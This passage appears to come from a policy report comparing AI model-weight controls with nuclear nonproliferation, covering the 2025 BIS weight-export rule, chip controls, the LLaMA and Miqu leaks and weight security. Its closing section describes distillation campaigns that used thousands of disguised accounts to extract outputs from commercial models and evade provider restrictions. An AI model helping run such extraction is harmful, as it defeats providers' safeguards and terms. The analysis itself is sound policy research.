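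In 1979 the government tested this law against *The Progressive*, a political magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and he said he had used only unclassified sources. The magazine sent the text to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials asked the magazine to remove the technical parts, and when it refused, they went to court.

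Judge Warren, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), sided with the government. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he found ideas in it that he could not find in public sources, and he thought they could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. His example was from the 1930s, when French physicists left the repeated splitting of atoms out of their equation for a chain reaction and no other physicist noticed for about a year. He answered the objection that other countries would get the bomb eventually by saying that time itself can matter. His reasoning applies the containment claim to an idea, and it requires only that secrecy delay other countries.

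Warren also reasoned that a wrongful ban would injure the freedom of the press, but a court could later correct that, while wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war. The Fifth Circuit reasoned similarly when it kept the gun files offline.

The ban lasted less than seven months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the main principles in another letter. According to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report of the time, the government gave up the day after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published Hansen's letter. The appeal court cancelled the injunction, and the magazine printed the article in November 1979, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's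 *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts. The appeal court therefore never decided whether the government can suppress information an author has pieced together from public sources.

The secret was vulnerable because several people could work it out independently, and the lawsuit gave them a reason to try. Weights are safer from this kind of exposure because nobody can deduce trillions of numbers from published papers, though a researcher may be able to guess how a company trained its model.

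### What the Khan network could and couldn't sell

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch firm involved in a European project to enrich uranium with centrifuges. He took documents home and built a network of suppliers to equip Pakistan's enrichment programme. By the mid-1980s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Pakistan had produced enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. It then moved from its first centrifuge, the P-1, to the P-2, which spun twice as fast. This left Khan with surplus P-1 parts, and he began selling through the network he had used for buying.

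Iran was apparently his first major customer and told inspectors that it had received centrifuge designs and sample machines. *AQ Khan Redux?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a much larger order from Libya, for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges that needed about a million parts. The network took over a factory in Malaysia to make many of them. In October 2003, officials removed a shipment of these parts from a ship, the *BBC China*, in the Italian port of Taranto. Libya had bought its first centrifuges in 1997 and was still waiting for equipment six years later.

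Designs were not enough, for two reasons. The first was that a programme needs a lot of equipment and material. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear expert at Harvard, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* that how to make a bomb is no secret and that the hard part is getting the material. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what else a country needs, including processing plants, several kinds of specialist, money and somewhere to test.

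The second was tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and can't fully write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, studied the spread of the bomb and interviewed designers. They concluded that tacit knowledge is so crucial that if every designer stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the weapon. Khan's network seems to have understood that its customers needed this skill. *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer* reports that a Swiss family working with the network gave Libya training as well as centrifuge data.

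Export controls did not work well in this case, since the authorities saw almost nothing of the Swiss family's help until Libya gave up its weapons programme. But a centrifuge plant needs factories and shipping, which governments could find and seize, unlike copies of the drawings.

Having a model's weights is very different from having a bomb design. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that countries with access to design information have often failed to build a bomb, whereas public weights let someone with moderate expertise use a model without the enormous computation needed to train it.

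### Flyorov and the silent journals

In 1939 scientists and newspapers openly discussed whether splitting uranium could produce a bomb. The research then began to disappear from print. The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007) describes four papers on uranium fission that a British government adviser sent to the Royal Society in November 1940, explaining that they could not be published because of secrecy.

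In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, looked through recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear topics had vanished, according to Scientific Russia's short biography *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Flyorov, who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon. He wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to build one too.

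Flyorov was not Stalin's only source. Soviet spies had begun reporting on British and American work shortly after the German invasion of June 1941, and Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies* credits those reports with drawing the Kremlin's attention to its nuclear scientists. History Today's *Radioactive Leak* says that Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, at first suspected the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. An archival summary of a letter by Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, attributes the small programme that Stalin started in late 1942 or early 1943 to both the spies and the scientists. Flyorov's inference probably helped, but it is impossible to say how much.

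The secrecy in this episode was deliberate, so it isn't evidence that regulation drives work underground against a government's wishes. The episode does show a drawback of secrecy that supporters of control can overlook. Withholding the papers concealed the results, but their absence showed an alert rival that there was something to conceal. An AI company would reveal less by ceasing to publish, because companies also keep their methods quiet for commercial reasons.

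### Osirak

Iraq is a better test of the secrecy claim, because it did run a covert programme. In June 1981 Israel attacked Osirak, an Iraqi reactor, to stop Iraq from using it to make a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* draws on Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme before the attack and that the attack triggered a covert one. The new programme had to take a harder, slower technical route and was badly run, but she concludes that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* adds that Saddam Hussein committed ten times as many scientists and as much money after the attack.

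Some still defend the older view that the attack substantially delayed an Iraqi bomb. The disagreement is largely about what Iraq would have done with the reactor. If Saddam meant to make plutonium there, Israel removed his quickest route to a bomb. Sceptics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and that Iraq would probably have lost its fuel supply if it had been caught trying. Defenders could also accept much of Braut-Hegghammer's evidence and still call the attack a success. The slower route left Iraq without a bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991, though Israel could not have planned on that war.

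The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* argues more generally that an attack may halt a programme for a while, then push it into secrecy and leave the attacker with a false sense of security.

Iraq's programme is hard to use as evidence that regulating weights would push development into secrecy, because Iraq was responding to bombs. A company that needs a licence to export its weights faces at worst a refusal or a penalty, so it has much less reason to hide. Iraq had also promised under the NPT not to build nuclear weapons, so it would have had to hide a weapons programme even if Israel had never attacked. The supplier rules had a smaller but more visible effect, leading Iraq to buy equipment that was not on the list.

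Iraq's programme went into hiding and took a slower route, so both claims can be true of the same programme. A government worried mainly about a rival's speed might accept that result, but one that needed to know what the rival was doing might not.

### Which part of AI is like fissile material?

The accounting that makes nuclear inspection possible does not work for weights, although they seem the obvious thing to control because they are the finished product of a costly industrial process. Taking 8 kg of plutonium from a store leaves it 8 kg short, whereas copying a weights file leaves the original in place and the accounts balanced. A file also gives off no radiation. Inspectors could look for signs of a break-in, but they could not detect a theft by checking the stock.

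Chips are a closer match to nuclear material than model weights are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that advanced AI chips, like nuclear material, are expensive, can be counted and come from a concentrated supply chain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating them like enriched uranium. It argues that computing power largely determines what a model can do, citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used and performance on standard tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes turning existing American chip controls into an international agreement. Countries that accepted verified rules on safety and security could buy large numbers of advanced chips, which is essentially the bargain nuclear suppliers offer.

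*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) estimates that direct inspections of large AI data centres would cost about as much as states accepted for nuclear inspections, or less. The estimate is rough, and it assumes that ordinary consumer chips can't be used to get round the rules. Inspectors would also need ways to check the data centres' chips without exposing their owners' secrets.

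Chips are still an imperfect match for nuclear material. They aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect smuggled chips the way they might detect plutonium. A laboratory can measure whether uranium is enriched below 20 per cent, but the same chip can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Hickey's argument that future inspectors will need technical ways to tell permitted AI systems from restricted ones. Customers can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet.

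Thresholds for nuclear material also stay useful for longer than thresholds for AI would. The IAEA has used the same significant quantities for uranium since 1980 because the physics of the material has not changed. But the number of chips needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls as chips and training methods improve, so a limit based on chips or training compute would need regular revision.

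Even a good control on chips would lose much of its effect once a developer released a model's weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* therefore calls for strong cybersecurity and for rules to be in place before weights are widely available, unlike the nuclear rules, which grew out of successive crises. Nuclear suppliers could still act usefully 18 years after India's test because every new country had to make or buy its own nuclear material. A rule on weights introduced that late could not control models that were already public.

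## The United States rule on closed model weights, 2025 to 2026

BIS issued the first United States export control on model weights in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. At the time, officials knew of no public model large enough to fall under it. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. There is therefore no record of whether the control worked, but its drafters had to deal with problems that any control on weights would face.

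### What control number 4E091 covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mostly with chips. It also added the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations to the list of items that need an export licence, under entry 4E091. That threshold is ten times the one at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a systemic risk.

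An exporter needed a licence to send such weights to any country. BIS reasoned that a single leak could spread the weights anywhere, because anyone with the file can copy and send it. A terrorist organisation that obtained the file might have the model's full abilities permanently. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove a developer's safeguards.

The rule was much lighter for companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 favoured places: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and eleven other European countries, including France and Germany. These companies could receive weights without a licence if they adopted certain security measures, and could then keep them anywhere except Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. An American developer could therefore run its model from a data centre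 in Brazil without a licence, though a Brazilian company would have needed one to receive the same weights.

The Brazilian company would probably not have got a licence. BIS planned to review such applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant gave a good reason for an exception. One passage of the rule applies this presumption to every application for weights, but a later, more detailed passage sets a presumption of approval for the favoured places and of denial for the rest.

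BIS classed weights as technology, so giving them to a foreign employee inside the United States would normally have been a deemed export. BIS waived the licence requirement for employees of companies from the United States or the favoured places, so a Chinese researcher at an American laboratory could have kept working with the weights.

A company outside the United States also needed a licence to send model weights abroad if it had trained a closed model of this size on chips subject to American export rules. Fine-tuning the model later on other equipment did not remove this requirement. BIS believed that training at this scale required advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. In principle, the rule therefore covered most of the world's largest closed models, but it would have been hard to enforce because BIS would have had to detect a file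 moving between two foreign countries.

The rule placed no new restrictions on using models through applications and APIs, so people abroad could keep using even the most advanced ones this way. BIS wanted them to, because they would get the benefits of the models without obtaining the weights.

### Counting to 10²⁶

According to BIS, a simple network needs six operations per weight for each piece of training data, two to process it and four to work out the correction. Training therefore takes 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of data. A model with 400 billion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 42 trillion tokens, since 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4.2 × 10¹³) is roughly 10²⁶.

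A compute threshold is practical because developers set a compute budget before training, so they know in advance whether a rule will apply to them, and officials don't have to test the model first. BIS also cited research showing that more compute is associated with better performance, "given a fixed model architecture". That qualification matters because better methods achieve the same ability with fewer operations. BIS accepted that a better measure might emerge and said it would consider alternatives.

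BIS chose a threshold of 10²⁶ because smaller models were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so controlling them would have achieved little. It expected the next generation of models, above the threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. China's later draft export controls on AI models use the same number.

The rule partly prevented developers from avoiding the threshold by distilling a large model into a small one. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it. For example, if a company trained a small model with 10²⁵ operations, mostly on the outputs of a closed model that had taken 2 × 10²⁶, the small model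 would count as at least 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations and need a licence. This provision relied on the company being honest about where its data came from, and on BIS having jurisdiction over the company's chips.

### Three exclusions

In 1996, the government denied encryption software the usual exemptions for public software and for products available abroad. BIS gave model weights a version of each exemption in 2025.

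The simplest exclusion was for published weights. 4E091 did not apply to a model that anyone could download, no matter how much compute was used to train it.

BIS also excluded models made by further training a published model, up to a limit. The exclusion ended when the extra training came to "more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ ‘operations’ or more than 25 percent" of a benchmark figure, "whichever is higher". Summaries tend to shorten this wording, but the exact terms affect the result. The introduction to the rule gives the first number as 2 × 10²⁵, but the control entry has 2.5 × 10²⁵. The benchmark figure is the number of operations needed to match the strongest published model. If that figure is 2 × 10²⁶, a quarter of it is 5 × 10²⁵, so a company could add that much training to a downloaded model and keep the result private without coming under 4E091.

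Under the third exclusion, a closed model needed no licence if it was trained with fewer operations than the same benchmark figure. The table shows how this would work for three closed models as stronger open-weight models appeared.

| Operations used to train the closed model | Benchmark figure below 10²⁶ | Benchmark figure 2 × 10²⁶ | Benchmark figure 3 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × 10²⁶ | Free | Free | Free |
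| 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Licence needed | Free | Free |
| 2.5 × 10²⁶ | Licence needed | Licence needed | Free |

One open release by anyone could thus raise the control threshold for every developer. If a Chinese company had published a strong enough model, the control would no longer have covered weaker American closed models. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a weaker closed model when a stronger one was free to download.

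The benchmark figure was the amount of compute needed to match the open model's ability, judged by a range of common tests, using the most efficient published methods. It would be lower than the compute the model's developer had used if the developer had wasted half of it, and higher if the developer had used more efficient methods that it kept secret. Exporters could rely on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a ruling. To give exporters certainty, BIS added that the figure should not fall when methods improved.

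BIS meant to exempt closed models that were less powerful than the best open one, but its test compared training operations rather than ability. BIS noted that closed developers' private methods get more ability out of the same compute. A closed model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations could therefore be more capable than an open one with a benchmark figure of 2 × 10²⁶ and still need no licence.

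The exclusion also roughly limited how long the control could last. If open-weight models stayed less than a year behind, as Bengio and colleagues estimated, many closed models would have dropped out of the control within about a year. That delay would do little about the terrorist in BIS's own example, who could wait. As the best open model improved, the exclusion would have covered more capable closed models, however dangerous that open model was. This is the problem of cumulative risk that Bengio and colleagues describe.

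### Why BIS exempted open weights

BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought publishing weights did more good than harm "for now". Small research groups use open models to study safety and defend against cyberattacks. Small companies build products that leading developers lack the expertise for, and BIS cited translation software as an example. Governments and independent researchers can examine the models for risks. BIS promised to keep watching those risks and to reconsider if they grew.

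The exemption left open the easiest way for weights to spread. A developer could post a large model for the whole world, including embargoed countries, without asking permission. BIS's reasons for worrying about a leak apply equally to a public release.

BIS could reply that companies rarely give away their most expensive product, so the developers with the most dangerous files were the least likely to publish them. Requiring a licence for publication would also have raised the free-speech question that the courts never settled for encryption. These are reasonable grounds for starting with closed models, but they depend on open models staying less capable than closed ones. BIS could not ensure that, because foreign developers could publish whatever they liked.

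The exemption also meant that the rule gave nobody a new reason to keep a model secret, since a developer could escape 4E091 by publishing its weights. Moving the training abroad would not have avoided the rule unless the developer also found chips outside American jurisdiction. A closed developer would most likely have kept the file at home and sold access to the model, as many already did. It might also have become more guarded about how much compute it had used, since that number determined whether it needed a licence. Because BIS never enforced the rule, nobody can check any of this against what companies did.

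### The cost of complying

When the Commerce Department abandoned the rule, it said the "burdensome new regulatory requirements" would have stifled innovation. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports other objections. NVIDIA and AMD argued that the export limits could push countries towards Chinese suppliers. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told senators that the rule had sent a message to 120 nations that they could not necessarily rely on American AI. The European Commission said the rule would have reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

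These objections were to the limits on chips, which affected buyers in most of the world, whereas only a few developers could train a model large enough to fall under 4E091. The control on weights ended along with a much larger rule that drew opposition for other reasons, so its end is weak evidence that controlling weights was unworkable.

BIS had estimated that the whole rule would add 800 filings, or about 400 hours of work at the half hour it allowed for each electronic application. That estimate excludes the security measures for stored weights, which would surely have cost much more. BIS gave companies until January 2026 to put those measures in place.

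Critics could also object to regulating models that hardly existed yet. One reply is that a rule is easiest to comply with before it covers any models, because developers can decide where to keep their weights before training them, and nobody has to recall copies from data centres abroad. The drawback is that BIS had to guess at what size models would become dangerous, and a wrong guess would have restricted harmless models or missed harmful ones.

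### Non-enforcement in May 2025 and rescission in November 2026

In May 2025, BIS announced a plan to rescind the rule, though some accounts, including the ABC News report, say the government rescinded it that month. According to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told BIS not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The formal rescission came 18 months later, as part of a new rule on chips. The table takes the original rule's dates from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, and the last two dates from National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

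| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule takes effect |
| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes it |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces that it will rescind the rule and will not enforce it |
| 15 May 2025 | Most of the rule's requirements were due to start applying to companies |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS releases the rule that formally rescinds it |
| 19 November 2026 | Scheduled date for the new rule to be published and take effect |

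For those 18 months 4E091 was still in the regulations, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether the May 2025 press release was a rule. Agencies have to submit their rules to Congress, which can overturn them.

The administration also had trouble agreeing on a replacement. In early 2026 the Commerce Department circulated a draft that would have required foreign owners of very large groups of chips to invest in American AI infrastructure. It withdrew the draft within weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. By the time the new rule appeared, the government had instead dealt with weights through its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

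### Control of rented chips

The AI Diffusion Rule had controlled both chips and weights. The November 2026 rule dropped the control on weights and extended the control on chips to cover what happens to them after export. Companies from China and the other embargoed countries already needed a licence to buy advanced chips, but they could rent the same computing power from a data centre in a third country. BIS had advised that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

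WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains the new test. BIS measures a chip's computing power as total processing performance (TPP), and aggregate TPP is the sum for a group of chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give companies from embargoed countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. BIS counts data centres together if they share their work as a single unit. If a data centre refuses to provide enough information about its customers, BIS will presume the exporter knew of a violation.

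The rule also applies to the data centre's owner or operator. If it starts renting its existing chips to such a customer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Operators already serving these customers have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS will consider applications case by case. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement.

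Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 750 NVIDIA H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The new limit therefore applies to customers far too small to train a model covered by 4E091.

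WilmerHale calls the limit notably low, because the 2025 rule let exporters send more than twice that amount in low-volume orders without a licence. The comparison is rough, because the allowance covered chips sold to a buyer in one year and was never open to companies from embargoed countries.

A Chinese company might still rent slightly less than the limit at each of several separate data centres. This would not help it train one large model, because splitting the training between sites would link them, and their chips would then be counted together. But it could run copies of a finished model at each site.

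Under 4E091, a Chinese company that trained a closed model in a Malaysian data centre would have needed a licence to send the finished weights to China, so BIS would have had to catch a file transfer that takes a few hours. Under the new rule, the data centre needs a licence before it rents out the chips. The data centre is easier to find and penalise because it has a building, an electricity supply and an interest in buying more American chips.

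BIS's legal authority for the rule is less certain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over remote access, but Congress did not pass the bill. WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule. BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

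The government was extending the controls to rented chips, but it had also relaxed them for some chips sold directly to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for H200-class chips with case-by-case review. How well chip controls work depends partly on such licensing decisions.

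### Chip smuggling and diversion

Chips are easier to track than files, but they still reach buyers who aren't supposed to have them. When BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, it cited press reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed. In 2023 it had begun requiring a licence for such subsidiaries wherever they were. Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule left some doubt about whether that requirement still applied, and BIS did not confirm that it did until 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

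The most prominent suspected case is Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, including Malaysia. According to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), it is also suspected of diverting advanced NVIDIA chips to China in violation of the export controls. Even if the suspicion is correct, it doesn't show how many chips are diverted in total.

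The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion than usual. American companies are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. The Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, which inspectors could compare with sales records.

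Controls on chips can slow a large project even if some chips are smuggled, because the project needs so many. At the rate assumed above, training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 chips. Each smuggled shipment supplies only a fraction of that, and each additional shipment gives customs officers or investigators another chance to notice, whereas a thief needs to copy the finished weights only once.

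## Leaks, theft and distillation

A developer that keeps its weights closed can still lose control of them through a leak or theft, and a rival can use distillation to gain some of the model's ability without having the weights. The two best-known leaks happened in 2023 and 2024, after the developers had shared the weights with outsiders. Distillation became a subject of dispute between governments in 2026, when American agencies accused six Chinese companies of using it on American models.

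### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Anyone could download the code for running it, but Meta gave the weights only to researchers and people in government and civil society who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to a torrent of the weights, which let people download them from each other's computers. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary model. Meta did not deny the leak, and told Vice that some people had tried to get round its approval process.

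Copies soon appeared on Hugging Face and GitHub, and Meta asked both sites to remove them. Its notice to GitHub, Meta (2023), concerned a repository called llama-dl, which held a script for downloading the weights from elsewhere. GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, including the original and all its copies. That figure doesn't measure how many people had the weights. The torrent kept working because no single website hosted it.

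Meta's notice relied on copyright, and it is uncertain whether copyright covers numbers that a computer has calculated from other people's text. Someone posted a prompt on GitHub requesting a draft counterclaim, which was to argue that nobody can hold copyright in networks trained on public data.

In June 2023 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) wrote to Meta about the risk that its leaked LLaMA model would be used for spam, fraud and malware. According to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*, they said Meta "should have known" the model would spread, given how few protections it had. Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download and permitted most commercial uses. The leak and the criticism had not made Meta more secretive. The release also meant that containing the first LLaMA would have delayed public access to a Llama model by less than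 five months.

### Miqu, January 2024

On about 28 January 2024 someone calling themselves Miqu Dev uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that it used the same prompt format as models from the French company Mistral AI. Early tests put it close to GPT-4, the leading model of the time, on one benchmark. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2 (VentureBeat, *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*).

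The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise its own model. A watermark may help identify who leaked a file, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the file.

Mensch proposed an edit to the model's page, suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", but Mistral did not ask Hugging Face to remove the model. Ten months later miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* still offered three versions of the file, from 25.5 to 48.8 gigabytes. Other users had converted the compressed weights back to a format that is easier to train, although this can't restore the precision lost in compression. According to Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, one user built a 120-layer model by stacking overlapping blocks of the original 80 layers.

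Mistral could be relaxed because it had better models by then and had started this one from weights Meta had already published. A company whose best model leaked would surely have sent takedown requests, but Meta's experience suggests they would have achieved little.

Neither leak shows how secure a closely guarded file would be, because Meta had sent LLaMA to many outsiders and Mistral had given its model to several customers. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers has to trust fewer people with the weights, though it still relies on its employees and often on a cloud company that hosts the weights.

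### How well developers guard their weights

Most discussions of weight security use a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines the scale's five levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
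| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

To reach a higher security level, a developer has to keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people access them and isolate the machines that hold them. The RAND report judged that level 5 was not yet achievable, and that reaching it would take companies years of work and require government help.

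Developers say more about their security goals than about the security they have achieved. Anthropic gave one of the clearer accounts in May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections with its Claude Opus 4 model. It said the protections should stop organised criminals and most other non-state attackers, but explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and states that target the company. This claim, which is the company's own assessment, corresponds roughly to level 3 on RAND's scale, or a little below because it excludes those insiders. Bengio and colleagues were no more confident in February 2026 about how data centres would fare against the best-resourced attackers.

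One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so the size of the file helps protect it. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would take about three and a half hours to send at a gigabit a second. At a hundredth of that speed, they would take about two weeks, giving the developer more time to notice the theft.

These levels matter to a government that wants to keep weights from a rival state. Export licensing only restrains people who would apply for a licence, which a foreign intelligence service would not do. In its 2025 rule, BIS tried to address theft by making security measures a condition of receiving weights without a licence. But if developers can stop criminals but not a determined state, the rule is weakest against the rival it mainly targets.

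### Why a rule about files misses distillation

In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a large one gives to every possible next token. Hosted services don't reveal enough of these probabilities for this method to work. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, companies instead send a stronger model many questions, collect the written answers and train their own model to predict them. Interconnects is the newsletter of Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helps build open models and uses such data himself.

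Distillation works better when the original model's answers include its step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of extracting reasoning that OpenAI's service was supposed to hide. Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing users Gemini's reasoning because it feared distillation.

A developer that distils a rival's model receives only ordinary text, which the rival sells to every customer, so a licence requirement for exporting the weights file never applies. The 2025 rule did cover some distillation, but only where data from one other model accounted for more than a tenth of the training. Large campaigns could stay far below that. If a developer trained a model that uses 100 billion weights per token on 400 billion tokens of a rival's answers, the formula BIS used would put that training at 6 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹¹, or 2.4 × 10²³, operations. That is about a quarter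 of one per cent of the training for a model at the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot AI had mostly sought Claude's skill at coding and using software tools. Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot.

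The American government then took up the accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo of 23 April in which the White House said that mostly China-based actors were using proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, American officials talked of an investigation and possible sanctions.

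On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint advisory that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. MeriTalk lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique but objected to the disguised accounts and the evasion of providers' controls.

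China's Ministry of Commerce had already rejected the accusation over Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, it argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly to depend on distillation. The day after the advisory, the ministry said that the allegations had no factual or legal basis and that companies everywhere, including American ones, distil models (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026). It also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. It called American providers' geographic restrictions unfair but did not address the disguised accounts.

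The ministry's point about American companies has some support. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American laboratory Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 to train its model Inkling. Sequoia notes that this was lawful because Kimi K2.5 is an open model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the equivalent use of their models. But the terms of service that forbid it are old, and Lambert wrote in February that no provider had acted against the smaller developers who broke them.

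The public evidence supports some parts of the American accusation better than others. The best-supported claim is that someone queried the models on a large scale through disguised accounts, because providers can see the traffic on their own services. Linking those accounts to particular companies takes more inference, and outsiders can't check the providers' records. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the advisory lists the models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. These details make the accusation specific, but they come from one side of the dispute.

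The claim that the companies trained on the answers is plausible, since they had little other reason to collect so many. Some Chinese models also identify themselves as Claude. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* treats this as a trace of training on Claude's output, though a model could also learn it from text on the web. The claim that distillation is the core of what these companies do has the least public support.

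### How much distillation adds

DeepSeek trained smaller models from the Qwen2.5 family on the output of its own model R1, which gives some idea of what distillation can transfer. The results in the table are from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). AIME and MATH consist of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA of graduate-level science questions.

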